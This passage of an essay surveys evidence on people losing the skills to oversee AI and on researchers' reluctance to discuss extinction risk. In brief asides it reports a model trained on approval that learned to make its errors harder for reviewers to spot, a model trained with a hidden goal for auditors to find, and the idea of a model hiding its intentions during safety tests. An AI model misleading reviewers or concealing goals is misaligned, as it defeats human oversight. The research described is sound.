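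AI can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro with 3,132 participants, in which the questions were designed so that the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. In one experiment, 35 percent of answers without AI were some form of "I don't know", compared with 1 percent when advice appeared automatically. Paying people for accuracy made them more careful, but AI still had much the same effect. Few real systems are wrong nearly all the time, so these experiments exaggerate how often deference does harm. They are more relevant to a system whose answers are reliable on most subjects and wrong on one that its users can't check.

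Surveys also suggest this, but the evidence is weaker. Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 knowledge workers in 2025 about their use of generative AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reports that workers with more confidence in the AI said they did less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves said they did more. The workers judged their own thinking, and the survey does not establish whether trust in AI made them less critical, since people might reasonably trust it more, and check it less, on easy tasks.

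Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if people had 100 million conversations a day. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those on software development.

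Among conversations that users rated, such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users liked them more than average, which gives companies a reason not to discourage them. But Sharma and colleagues measured a risk visible in single conversations, and they explicitly treat skill loss as separate. Someone who asks Claude to write every message to his girlfriend may be able to write them himself. The low rate in software is mildly reassuring about engineers, but Sharma and colleagues looked for users surrendering their values, so they would not have counted an engineer who approves code without reading it.

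*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) is the most famous study on this subject but one of the least informative. Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and most of them could not quote from an essay they had just finished. Newspapers reported that AI was damaging people's brains, though the researchers had asked journalists not to describe it that way. Weaker connectivity may only mean that the task took less effort, as it would for someone using a calculator. Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which the ChatGPT users had to write without it. The study compared them with people who had already practised writing unaided three times, so one would expect a difference even if ChatGPT had done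 no harm.

### Engineers who review AI-written code

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested more directly whether people understand code that an AI has written for them. In their study, 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and more accurately but understood much less of their own code. When everyone then had to extend the game without the agent, the agent users did only slightly better than the chatbot users, despite starting with better code. Students who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand least, yet students preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

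Students who knew more about web programming understood more of the code, even when an agent had written it, so training still helped. But the students were not professional reviewers and had no reason to expect questions about it. They might have read the code more carefully if they could have lost their jobs over a mistake.

Professional developers report some of the same problems. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do and spent less time reviewing each other's changes. They thought they found and fixed bugs about as often as before. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues observed 20 professionals for *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) and found that experts more often broke a task into parts and reviewed the results critically, while novices more often copied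 and pasted. The ways of working that preserved people's understanding also tended to get less of the task done, so a company in a hurry would have an obvious reason to avoid them.

However, experience in programming may not be enough. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that seniority did not reliably predict how well developers worked with AI. Developers could understand code they had not written if it followed familiar conventions, but somebody had to check that it did. But in Choudhuri's (2026) survey of 331 developers, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, 37 percent described doing work with AI that had previously been beyond them. All worked at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. Developers are also least able to tell whether AI has done work properly when that work is unfamiliar to them.

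Reviewers can miss an AI's mistakes even if they have lost no skill. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained a model on human approval, a common way of making models more helpful. The training barely improved the model's programs, but reviewers working to a time limit became 18 percentage points more likely to accept an incorrect one. The training had made its mistakes harder to spot. AI can also help reviewers. OpenAI reported in 2024 that people who checked code with CriticGPT, a model trained to find faults, outperformed unaided reviewers 60 percent of the time. Oversight therefore depends on the system under review and the reviewer's tools as well as the reviewer's skill, and skilled reviewers may fall behind because the systems improve faster than they do.

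There is much less evidence on researchers who supervise AI-led research, partly because nobody may know the right answer to a research question in advance. Experimenters can get around this by planting the answer. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams of researchers to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its internals or training data, failed. The exercise shows that skilled people can sometimes find a concealed fault, at least if they know there is one. It did not test whether years of relying on AI make them worse at this, but repeating it with teams who do and don't rely on AI would be a good way to find out.

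### Skills in whole populations

Good international tests already exist for literacy and numeracy, two of the abilities that Critch and Krueger want to track. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tests 15-year-olds through its PISA programme. Between 2018 and 2022, average scores in its member countries fell by 10 points in reading and 15 in mathematics, and the mathematics drop equals about three-quarters of a year of school. The OECD also tested about 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023. Compared with a decade earlier, literacy had improved in Finland and Denmark and had stagnated or fallen elsewhere. The average American literacy score fell from 271 in 2017 to 258 in 2023. Numeracy trends were better, and scores rose in several countries.

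These tests took place too early for AI to explain the results. Almost all the pupils sat the 2022 test before ChatGPT came out that November, and their reading scores had already been falling for about a decade. The adults' test also began before ChatGPT's release, and few adults could have used ChatGPT for long before taking it. School closures during the pandemic, smartphones, ageing and migration are more plausible causes, depending on the country.

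These declines also make AI's later effect harder to measure. Pupils who sat the next PISA test in 2025 had been able to use chatbots for more than two years, but schools were still recovering from the pandemic and many had banned phones. A further fall in scores might be the earlier decline continuing, and a recovery could hide some harm from AI. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to compare otherwise similar schools that adopted AI at different times, preferably with the timing assigned at random.

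Attention and memory are harder to track because no regular international survey covers them. Andrzejewski and colleagues (2024) combined results from a standard concentration test taken by more than 21,000 people in 32 countries between 1990 and 2021, and found that adults' performance had improved moderately. This makes popular claims that attention spans have collapsed doubtful. However, a short test in a quiet room may not show how long people can concentrate at work, such as when reviewing 400 pages of AI-written analysis.

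### From lower scores to failed oversight

A lower quiz score does not show that someone is unable to oversee AI. Most of the experiments tested people minutes or hours after they used AI, often on skills they were only beginning to learn. The Turkish pupils could presumably still learn the mathematics, and the programmers could still learn Trio from its manual.

A modest loss could still matter where a single missed fault is dangerous. If a reviewer who catches 80 of every 100 serious faults loses a fifth of her detection rate, as the Polish doctors did, she catches 64 and misses 36 instead of 20. Two such reviewers who make mistakes independently would together miss 4 faults in 100 before their skills decline and about 13 afterwards. But if both depend on the same AI assistant, they may overlook the same faults, and the second reviewer adds little.

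People would become unable to oversee AI only if almost everyone with the relevant training lost their skills and could not recover them in time. No study has found anything like that. The findings on Norwegian doctors and senior patent lawyers are evidence against it, but they cover only months or a few years, and neither group had to check a system more capable than themselves.

There is better evidence that people check AI output carelessly than that they lose skills. Radiologists followed wrong suggestions, and students accepted edits without reading them, although many could have done better. An AI company could reduce careless checking fairly quickly by giving reviewers more time and having them reach their own view before they see the AI's. Replacing reviewers who had never learned the work would be much harder. The weak results among junior lawyers and novice programmers are an early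 reason to worry about this.

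## How reluctance to discuss extinction could raise the risk

In discourse impairment, Critch and Krueger's fourth condition, people and institutions fail to deal with extinction risk together because they have trouble communicating about it. This can happen even when the people involved are capable and some of them know exactly what is wrong. For example, a reviewer who finds a dangerous fault in an AI system can do harm by keeping quiet about it.

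### Silence without impairment

Nothing is wrong with a discussion in which two researchers read each other's arguments and still put the risk at 1 percent and 50 percent. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun assess the risk so differently that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. Open argument is probably the best way to find out who is wrong.

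People may also say little about extinction because they aren't worried. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how, after the open letters of 2023, the public moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. People who have lost interest aren't hiding anything, but those who never looked into the subject are harder to classify. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. They might worry more if their colleagues felt able to raise the subject, which would be a case of impairment, or they might have already judged the idea too far-fetched to study.

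Some secrecy is justified. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard began urging colleagues to keep their results on nuclear chain reactions out of the journals, where German scientists would read them. Enrico Fermi agreed to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor, and the Germans, misled by their own measurement, relied on scarce heavy water instead. But Szilard also made sure that his government knew of the danger, by helping Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb. Secrecy impairs discussion when it keeps the people who have to decide what to do from learning of the danger at all.

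### Critch and Krueger's four causes

False alarms are one cause of this reluctance, because people stop listening when too many concerns turn out to be unreasonable. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about extinction. Writing about it in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Readers who remember that prediction have some reason to discount later ones.

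Even careful people will raise false alarms. If a researcher correctly says that each of ten systems has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, on average nine of them will cause none. Anyone alive to check a prediction of human extinction will find that it was wrong, so forecasters can't earn trust by being right about extinction, though they can earn some by being right about smaller things, such as what next year's models will be able to do.

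A second cause is politicisation, in which people's views on the danger come to depend on their party. Critch and Krueger give the example of climate change, citing research suggesting that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. By September 2026, AI had not divided American politicians as clearly. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" while Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on legislation to pause AI development. But Cruz had earlier opposed AI regulation, arguing that it would help China. If one party supports every remedy and the other opposes them all, their voters may well come to disagree about the danger too.

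Researchers may also fear spreading dangerous information. Suppose a team discovers how a model could hide its intentions during safety tests. Publishing the method would help other developers look for the problem, but it might also help someone build a model that passes tests it should fail. If the team tells nobody, the next developer may miss the flaw. Szilard's solution of telling a few people in confidence is harder when those people work for competitors.

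The last cause on the list is association with science fiction. In early 2025 Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast, "How real is the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity?" Later, before asking Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could pause AI development, an interviewer assured him that he did not mean "the ultimate Skynet scenario", a reference to the *Terminator* films. Such phrases make the subject easier to bring up but also easier to dismiss as a joke. Fiction may lead other people to take the risk more seriously. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes the claim that the public fears AI because of films and books rather than any rational assessment.

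### Contracts, shares and reputations

Contracts, which Critch and Krueger's list leaves out, can also discourage employees from discussing risks. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after a public outcry. Two months later, as Swoboda and colleagues recount, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's agreements stopped staff from alerting the authorities to safety risks. A critic's post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* alleges that Anthropic concealed similar clauses in its severance agreements. Such clauses can work even if a company never enforces them, because employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less.

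Money can also discourage people from talking about extinction. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, gave up his equity to leave. He left weeks before a stock market listing that could value the company at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A colleague who keeps her shares has a financial reason not to say anything that might lower their price. If she warns about extinction anyway, critics may dismiss her warning as advertising for the product.

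Others fear for their reputations. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). *Climate of silence* (Geiger and Swim, 2016) reports a similar motive among students worried about climate change. Those who thought others didn't share their concern expected to seem less competent if they brought it up. This expectation explained their reluctance better than a fear of seeming unfriendly did, and scientists have even more to lose than students by seeming incompetent.

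### How silence becomes a collective mistake

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for publicly misrepresenting one's preferences because of social pressure. It goes further than self-censorship, which is only keeping quiet. For example, an employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release falsifies her preference if she gives in to pressure and votes to release it.

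Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used the idea to explain why revolutions take nearly everyone by surprise. People who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which keeps the opposition looking weak. A small event that makes the opposition seem slightly larger can bring down a government that had looked secure.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people in a group hold an opinion but believe that few others share it. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, the institute's head, Nate Soares, describes a dinner at which he encouraged the guests to speak frankly to an elected official. The boldest guest suggested that future AI systems might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as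 three years. Soares campaigns for blunter warnings and chose the anecdote, so it is weak evidence of how common such dinners are.

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how much can depend on a single person. His example was a potential riot of 100 people, but it works just as well with ten researchers at an AI company, all of whom privately think that the next model is too dangerous to release. Each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must speak before she will. Suppose the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9:

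1. The researcher with a threshold of 0 speaks without waiting for anyone.
2. One person has now spoken, so the researcher with a threshold of 1 joins in.
3. Two have spoken, which is enough for the researcher with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

If the second researcher's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first still speaks, but the other nine stay silent because each is waiting for at least two people to speak. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, and nobody's beliefs change. But an outsider who would have seen ten alarmed researchers now sees only one, who looks like a crank.

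*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general rule. Everyone in a group of N people will speak only if, for every number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people have a threshold of L or less. In the second case, only one person has a threshold of 1 or less, so the process stops at one speaker. The process can stall even when everyone feels strongly. If all ten researchers had a threshold of 1, nobody would speak, because each would need one other person to speak first.

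Real people are less predictable than those in the model. In the second case, if any of the nine silent researchers blurted out her fears, two people would have spoken and the rest would follow. When Macy and Evtushenko added a little random behaviour to the model, small differences in thresholds mattered much less, even though people could also fall silent again by chance.

Events at Anthropic somewhat resembled this process. After Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both lead research teams there, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. Fortune (2026) credited Coxon with giving other researchers an opening to say they were uncomfortable. But prominent people in AI had voiced similar fears for years, so Hubinger and Marks might have been willing to speak without him.

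### From silence to a deployment

Suppose five reviewers are deciding whether a company should release a model, and each has noticed a different, independent warning sign that triples the odds that the model is dangerous. If the odds were 1 to 99 at the start, each reviewer now thinks they are 3 to 99, a chance of about 3 percent, and may reasonably decide not to raise the concern. Together, the five signs multiply the odds by 3^5, or 243, which raises the chance to 71 percent. The reviewers could therefore approve a model that is probably dangerous, even though each reasoned well, because they never told each other what they had noticed. In Critch and Krueger's scheme, this would be a case of unrecognised power or unrecognised misalignment. If all five had noticed the same sign, discussing it would not have changed their estimates.

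People may also keep quiet when they know enough to object. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, opposed the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in memos but said little in the crucial meetings. After the invasion failed, he reproached himself for his silence, though he suspected that objecting would only have given him a reputation as a nuisance. An engineer in a meeting about launching an AI system could easily stay quiet for the same reason.

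Silence could also lead competing developers into a race that neither wants. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of an AI race, when the danger falls within a certain range, each firm will hold back only if it expects its rival to do so. If the heads of both firms are frightened in private but confident in public, each will expect the other to race, and both may do so. Speaking openly would help only to a limited extent, because a firm might exaggerate its fears to slow a competitor down.

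Regulators depend on experts to tell them what could go wrong. Soares thinks that excessive caution hurt SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He argues that people who believed AI might kill everyone would hardly ask for annual reports, so politicians took the bill for ordinary regulation of a growing industry. One of its drafters concluded instead that the bill was slightly too controversial and might have become law if they had watered it down further. Soares admits that the governor's veto in 2024 fits both explanations. A blunt warning might have lost the bill some supporters, but regulators who hear only about reporting requirements have little reason to seek the power to stop a deployment.

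All of this assumes that people would act differently if they knew what others thought. But in 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies talked openly about catastrophe and kept building more powerful systems, with only short pauses. Open discussion is clearly not enough to produce restraint, though it may be necessary.

### Arguments that extinction talk does harm

Many critics think that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as spreading misinformation, treating people unfairly and invading their privacy. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument like this:

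1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. So talk of extinction distracts from the harm that AI does today.

They find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in the year after ChatGPT's release, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives also dominate policy debates in industries that play down their risks, as tobacco companies did. And California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from AI, but signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems. They also question the second premise, because attention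 to one danger need not come at the expense of another, and rules against present harms may also reduce future ones.

This reply is convincing against the claim that governments have abandoned present problems, but less so against the weaker claim that they would have done more about them if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept there may be some distraction, for instance when researchers have to choose between cleaning biased data and studying how to control future systems.

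Another objection is that warnings advertise AI, because investors will pay for a product that seems powerful enough to end the world. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that such warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". The companies' behaviour makes this suspicion understandable. In June 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* described the two companies' leaders calling for binding rules, or for an international body that could slow development, while the companies filed to sell shares to the public. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that critics see hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing" when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions on going faster.

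However, a warning can be true even if a company profits from it, and some people who give such warnings have nothing to sell. Coxon gave up money to give his. Most industries also avoid suggesting that their products might kill their customers. AI may be an exception, because the abilities that would make it dangerous are largely the ones that make it valuable. This makes the companies' motives hard to judge.

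Warnings can also draw people into the race. Someone who learns that AI might become powerful enough to destroy humanity also learns that it might give its owner enormous power, and may decide that responsible people had better build it first. For example, Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for about two decades, played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, partly over safety, and built one of its strongest competitors. Silence in the early 2000s might therefore have slowed AI development. It would be much less useful now, because governments and investors already know how powerful AI could become. They would still be attracted to that power but would no longer hear from the people who fear it.

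Finally, people who think extinction is almost certain may see no point in trying to prevent it. Whether a warning has this effect presumably depends on its content. People who hear that the risk is 10 percent still have good reason to try to reduce it, and a warning is less likely to cause despair if it includes something they can do.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the AI researcher Bengio replies to sceptics that, with stakes this high, we should want very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. That is a good reason to investigate the danger, but it doesn't justify being careless about false alarms.

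### More talk or more accurate talk

The processes that hide a justified fear can also spread an unjustified one. Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it to others. Lichtenberg points out that such a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, while Jan Leike's very similar post on resigning from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg thinks growing public anger about data centres had made Coxon's audience more receptive, and that anger has little to do with whether AI could cause extinction.

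Granovetter's example also works in reverse. Suppose the ten researchers all think the risk is negligible, but each will sign an alarming statement once enough colleagues have signed. If their thresholds run from 0 to 9, all ten sign. Because people may hide fear or express fear they don't feel, an anonymous survey would be a better way to measure what a group believes than counting those who speak out.

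Sceptics may also have reasons to keep quiet. Marks says that more senior employees at AI companies are generally more concerned. A junior researcher who finds extinction far-fetched might not want to tell her boss. If everyone at such a company spoke honestly, overall alarm could fall.

A researcher's sincere estimate of extinction risk can still mislead the public. Axios explains that inside an AI lab, "a 10 percent chance of extinction" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while the public hears it as they would hear an aircraft maker admit to a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. If the researcher also explains how she reached her estimate and what evidence would change it, other people have a chance to find her mistakes.

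To prevent discourse impairment, Critch and Krueger suggest monitoring whether AI researchers feel comfortable stating their views honestly to each other and to the public. This would protect sceptics as well as those who are worried. They also suggest checking whether public opinion agrees with the expert consensus. That is difficult while experts have no consensus, but the public could at least know how widely experts disagree. Soares urges people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often", which would include people who think the risk is only 1 percent.

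## Evidence on who avoids the subject and what talking about it does

Critch and Krueger suggested monitoring whether AI researchers feel comfortable stating their views honestly, but hardly anyone has done this. Many surveys ask researchers how likely they think a catastrophe is, but very few ask whether they would give the same answer in front of their boss.

### Do researchers hold back?

A survey by a firm called Movchan Agency comes closest. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82 percent of the AI workers surveyed had kept a concern to themselves in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and more than half had done so more than once. When asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent mentioned fear of losing equity.

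However, the question covered any concern about safety, capability or accuracy, so an engineer who said nothing when a salesman exaggerated a chatbot's accuracy would count as silent even if she had never thought about extinction. People in other industries also keep quiet. Frances Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85 percent said they had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. AI workers may be no quieter than anyone else, though the concerns they don't raise could matter more.

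AIWI, a non-profit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, has designed a more useful survey. It anonymously asks staff at six leading AI companies about barriers to speaking up, and AIWI plans to publish the results. Because participation is voluntary, staff with a grievance may be overrepresented. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees about internal whistleblowing channels.

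Researchers may also say little about extinction because other things worry them more. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI. Only 3 percent of 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, though more mentioned control or alignment. The figure was about the same in universities as in industry. If shares and contracts were the main reason people kept quiet, academics should have mentioned extinction more often than those in industry.

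Researchers sound more worried when asked directly. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 78 percent of respondents agreed that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Together, the two surveys suggest that most researchers take the danger somewhat seriously but have more immediate worries, which looks more like a difference in priorities than a widespread hidden fear. But the people closest to the most powerful systems are a small minority of AI researchers, so surveys of the whole field could easily miss what they think.

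### Contracts, dismissals and the law

The best-documented case of pressure to keep quiet is OpenAI's old agreement for departing employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign it in 2024 and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. His case became public because he refused, so it doesn't show how many others signed and said nothing.

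In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements were too broad. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws mostly protect people who report violations of the law, and it was not illegal to build a system that might kill everyone.

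California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees who report a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues consider that threshold too high, but a warning about extinction would meet it. A bigger limitation is that the law covers only staff whose job includes handling serious safety risks, and only reports made within the company or to the authorities, so it would not protect a researcher who posted her fears online. A federal bill from the Republican senator Chuck Grassley would cover anyone at an AI company who discloses a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law. In June 2026 he and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed adding nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill.

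OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October 2026, two days after its president signed the White House Accord, which asks companies to work with outside evaluators. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), an opinion piece, reports that OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and that they denied going beyond their jobs. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for an evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Another, Mikita Balesni, said he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

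Outsiders cannot tell which account is true, and Koch is not a neutral judge because he helps whistleblowers for a living. AI companies do have secrets that competitors and foreign governments would like to steal. But their remaining staff can't tell which account is true either, so they will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Critch and Krueger worried that researchers might withhold dangerous information to protect the public. Here the pressure to withhold information comes from an employer, and it affects conversations with evaluators, whose job is to find problems.

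Many employees now talk anyway. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that in November, more than two dozen sources said the gap between AI's power and people's control over it was growing dangerously fast. But people usually speak to reporters as unnamed sources when they think they would suffer for speaking openly.

### The example of climate science

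Climate forecasts are old enough to check for signs that experts understate danger. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues did this in *Climate Change Prediction* (2013). Average temperatures had risen about as much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had projected, but some effects had arrived faster. Sea level, for example, had been rising by about 3.3 millimetres a year since the early 1990s, while the panel's best estimate was less than 2. Brysse and colleagues argue that scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama", because their profession values restraint and because being wrong is more embarrassing when the claim was dramatic.

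Avoiding a subject is hard to distinguish from ordinary uncertainty about it. The IPCC's 2007 projections of sea level left out some possible acceleration in polar ice loss because the available models could not represent it, and the panel said so. Leaving out what you can't calculate is reasonable, but it lowers the forecast whenever the missing part would have made things worse.

AI experts have also underestimated AI progress when a high forecast would not have made them look alarmist. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, they gave on average less than a 10 percent chance that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but two systems did. Low forecasts are therefore poor evidence of self-censorship. A better test would be to ask the same researchers for their estimates twice, once anonymously and once under their own names.

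### From one sentence to open alarm

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and the heads of the main AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It made headlines, but the public did not take up the subject. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) note that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the statement and several summits.

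Three years later the subject was widely discussed, and after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, even the heads of the leading companies joined in. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin gives three reasons for the change in mood: the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's report that users had tried to get help with research relevant to biological weapons, and the gradual effect of more people using AI and talking about it. Two of the three are events and experience rather than arguments. Forbes Australia reported that in November Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

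Company heads and senior scientists now say such things under their own names, so it seems unlikely that a researcher would still damage her reputation just by taking extinction seriously. The association with science fiction also seems to do less harm than Critch and Krueger feared, at least in some settings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people who heard about the break-in brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*. The comparison did not stop them from taking the news seriously. The script they heard included an acknowledgement that the danger sounded like Hollywood, which may have helped.

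False alarms could become a bigger problem. Coxon said AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the three-year period Christiano mentioned ends in November 2029. Neither said disaster was certain, but few people will remember that if nothing happens.

When Quinnipiac asked Americans in September 2026 how concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival, 73 percent said they were somewhat or very concerned, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). The figure includes people who are only somewhat concerned about a possibility, so it does not mean that 73 percent expect a catastrophe or would change their vote over it.

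It is also unclear how much opinion has changed. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that about 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI and that this figure had been steady. But *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that such concern had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Both cite work by the Seismic Foundation, so they are presumably describing different questions. Measuring the trend reliably would require asking one question in the same words every year.

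### "Safety", "security" and "Super Intelligence"

Governments, by contrast, moved away from talking about AI safety for a while. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in 2023, but the 2025 successor in Paris was called the "AI Action Summit". Vice President JD Vance told delegates there, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and spoke about opportunity instead. Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025, the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

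An organisation can change its name and still work on the subject. The British institute kept testing advanced models, and a few months after the change it launched a programme to fund research on keeping AI under human control. It gave up work on bias and free speech, so "security" arguably describes a narrower interest in the worst dangers. The American change looks more like avoidance, since "innovation" does not refer to a danger, though that centre also kept testing models for some security risks.

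President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 went further, telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence". Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the change as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Trump said he made the change because the word "artificial" made the technology sound "fake", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

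The name "Super Intelligence" is an odd choice for calming people down, since it makes AI sound more powerful. A larger problem is that it blurs the distinction between superintelligence and ordinary AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that the order takes its definition from an existing law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. That definition includes spam filters. When Bernie Sanders called on Congress in early December to ban superintelligence, he meant something far more capable than that. Anyone who reads his proposal with the official definition in mind will think he wants to ban nearly all software that makes predictions.

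So far the confusion is minor. Giella found that departments mostly comply but often use both terms, and half of the twelve projects in one Department of Energy announcement still had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Trump said in December that the technology "might be too super" and that people should be a little careful with it. Officials who talk like this still acknowledge some danger, though they make it sound like a side effect of success.

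### What extinction talk does to an audience

The best evidence on distraction comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Except for a control group, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

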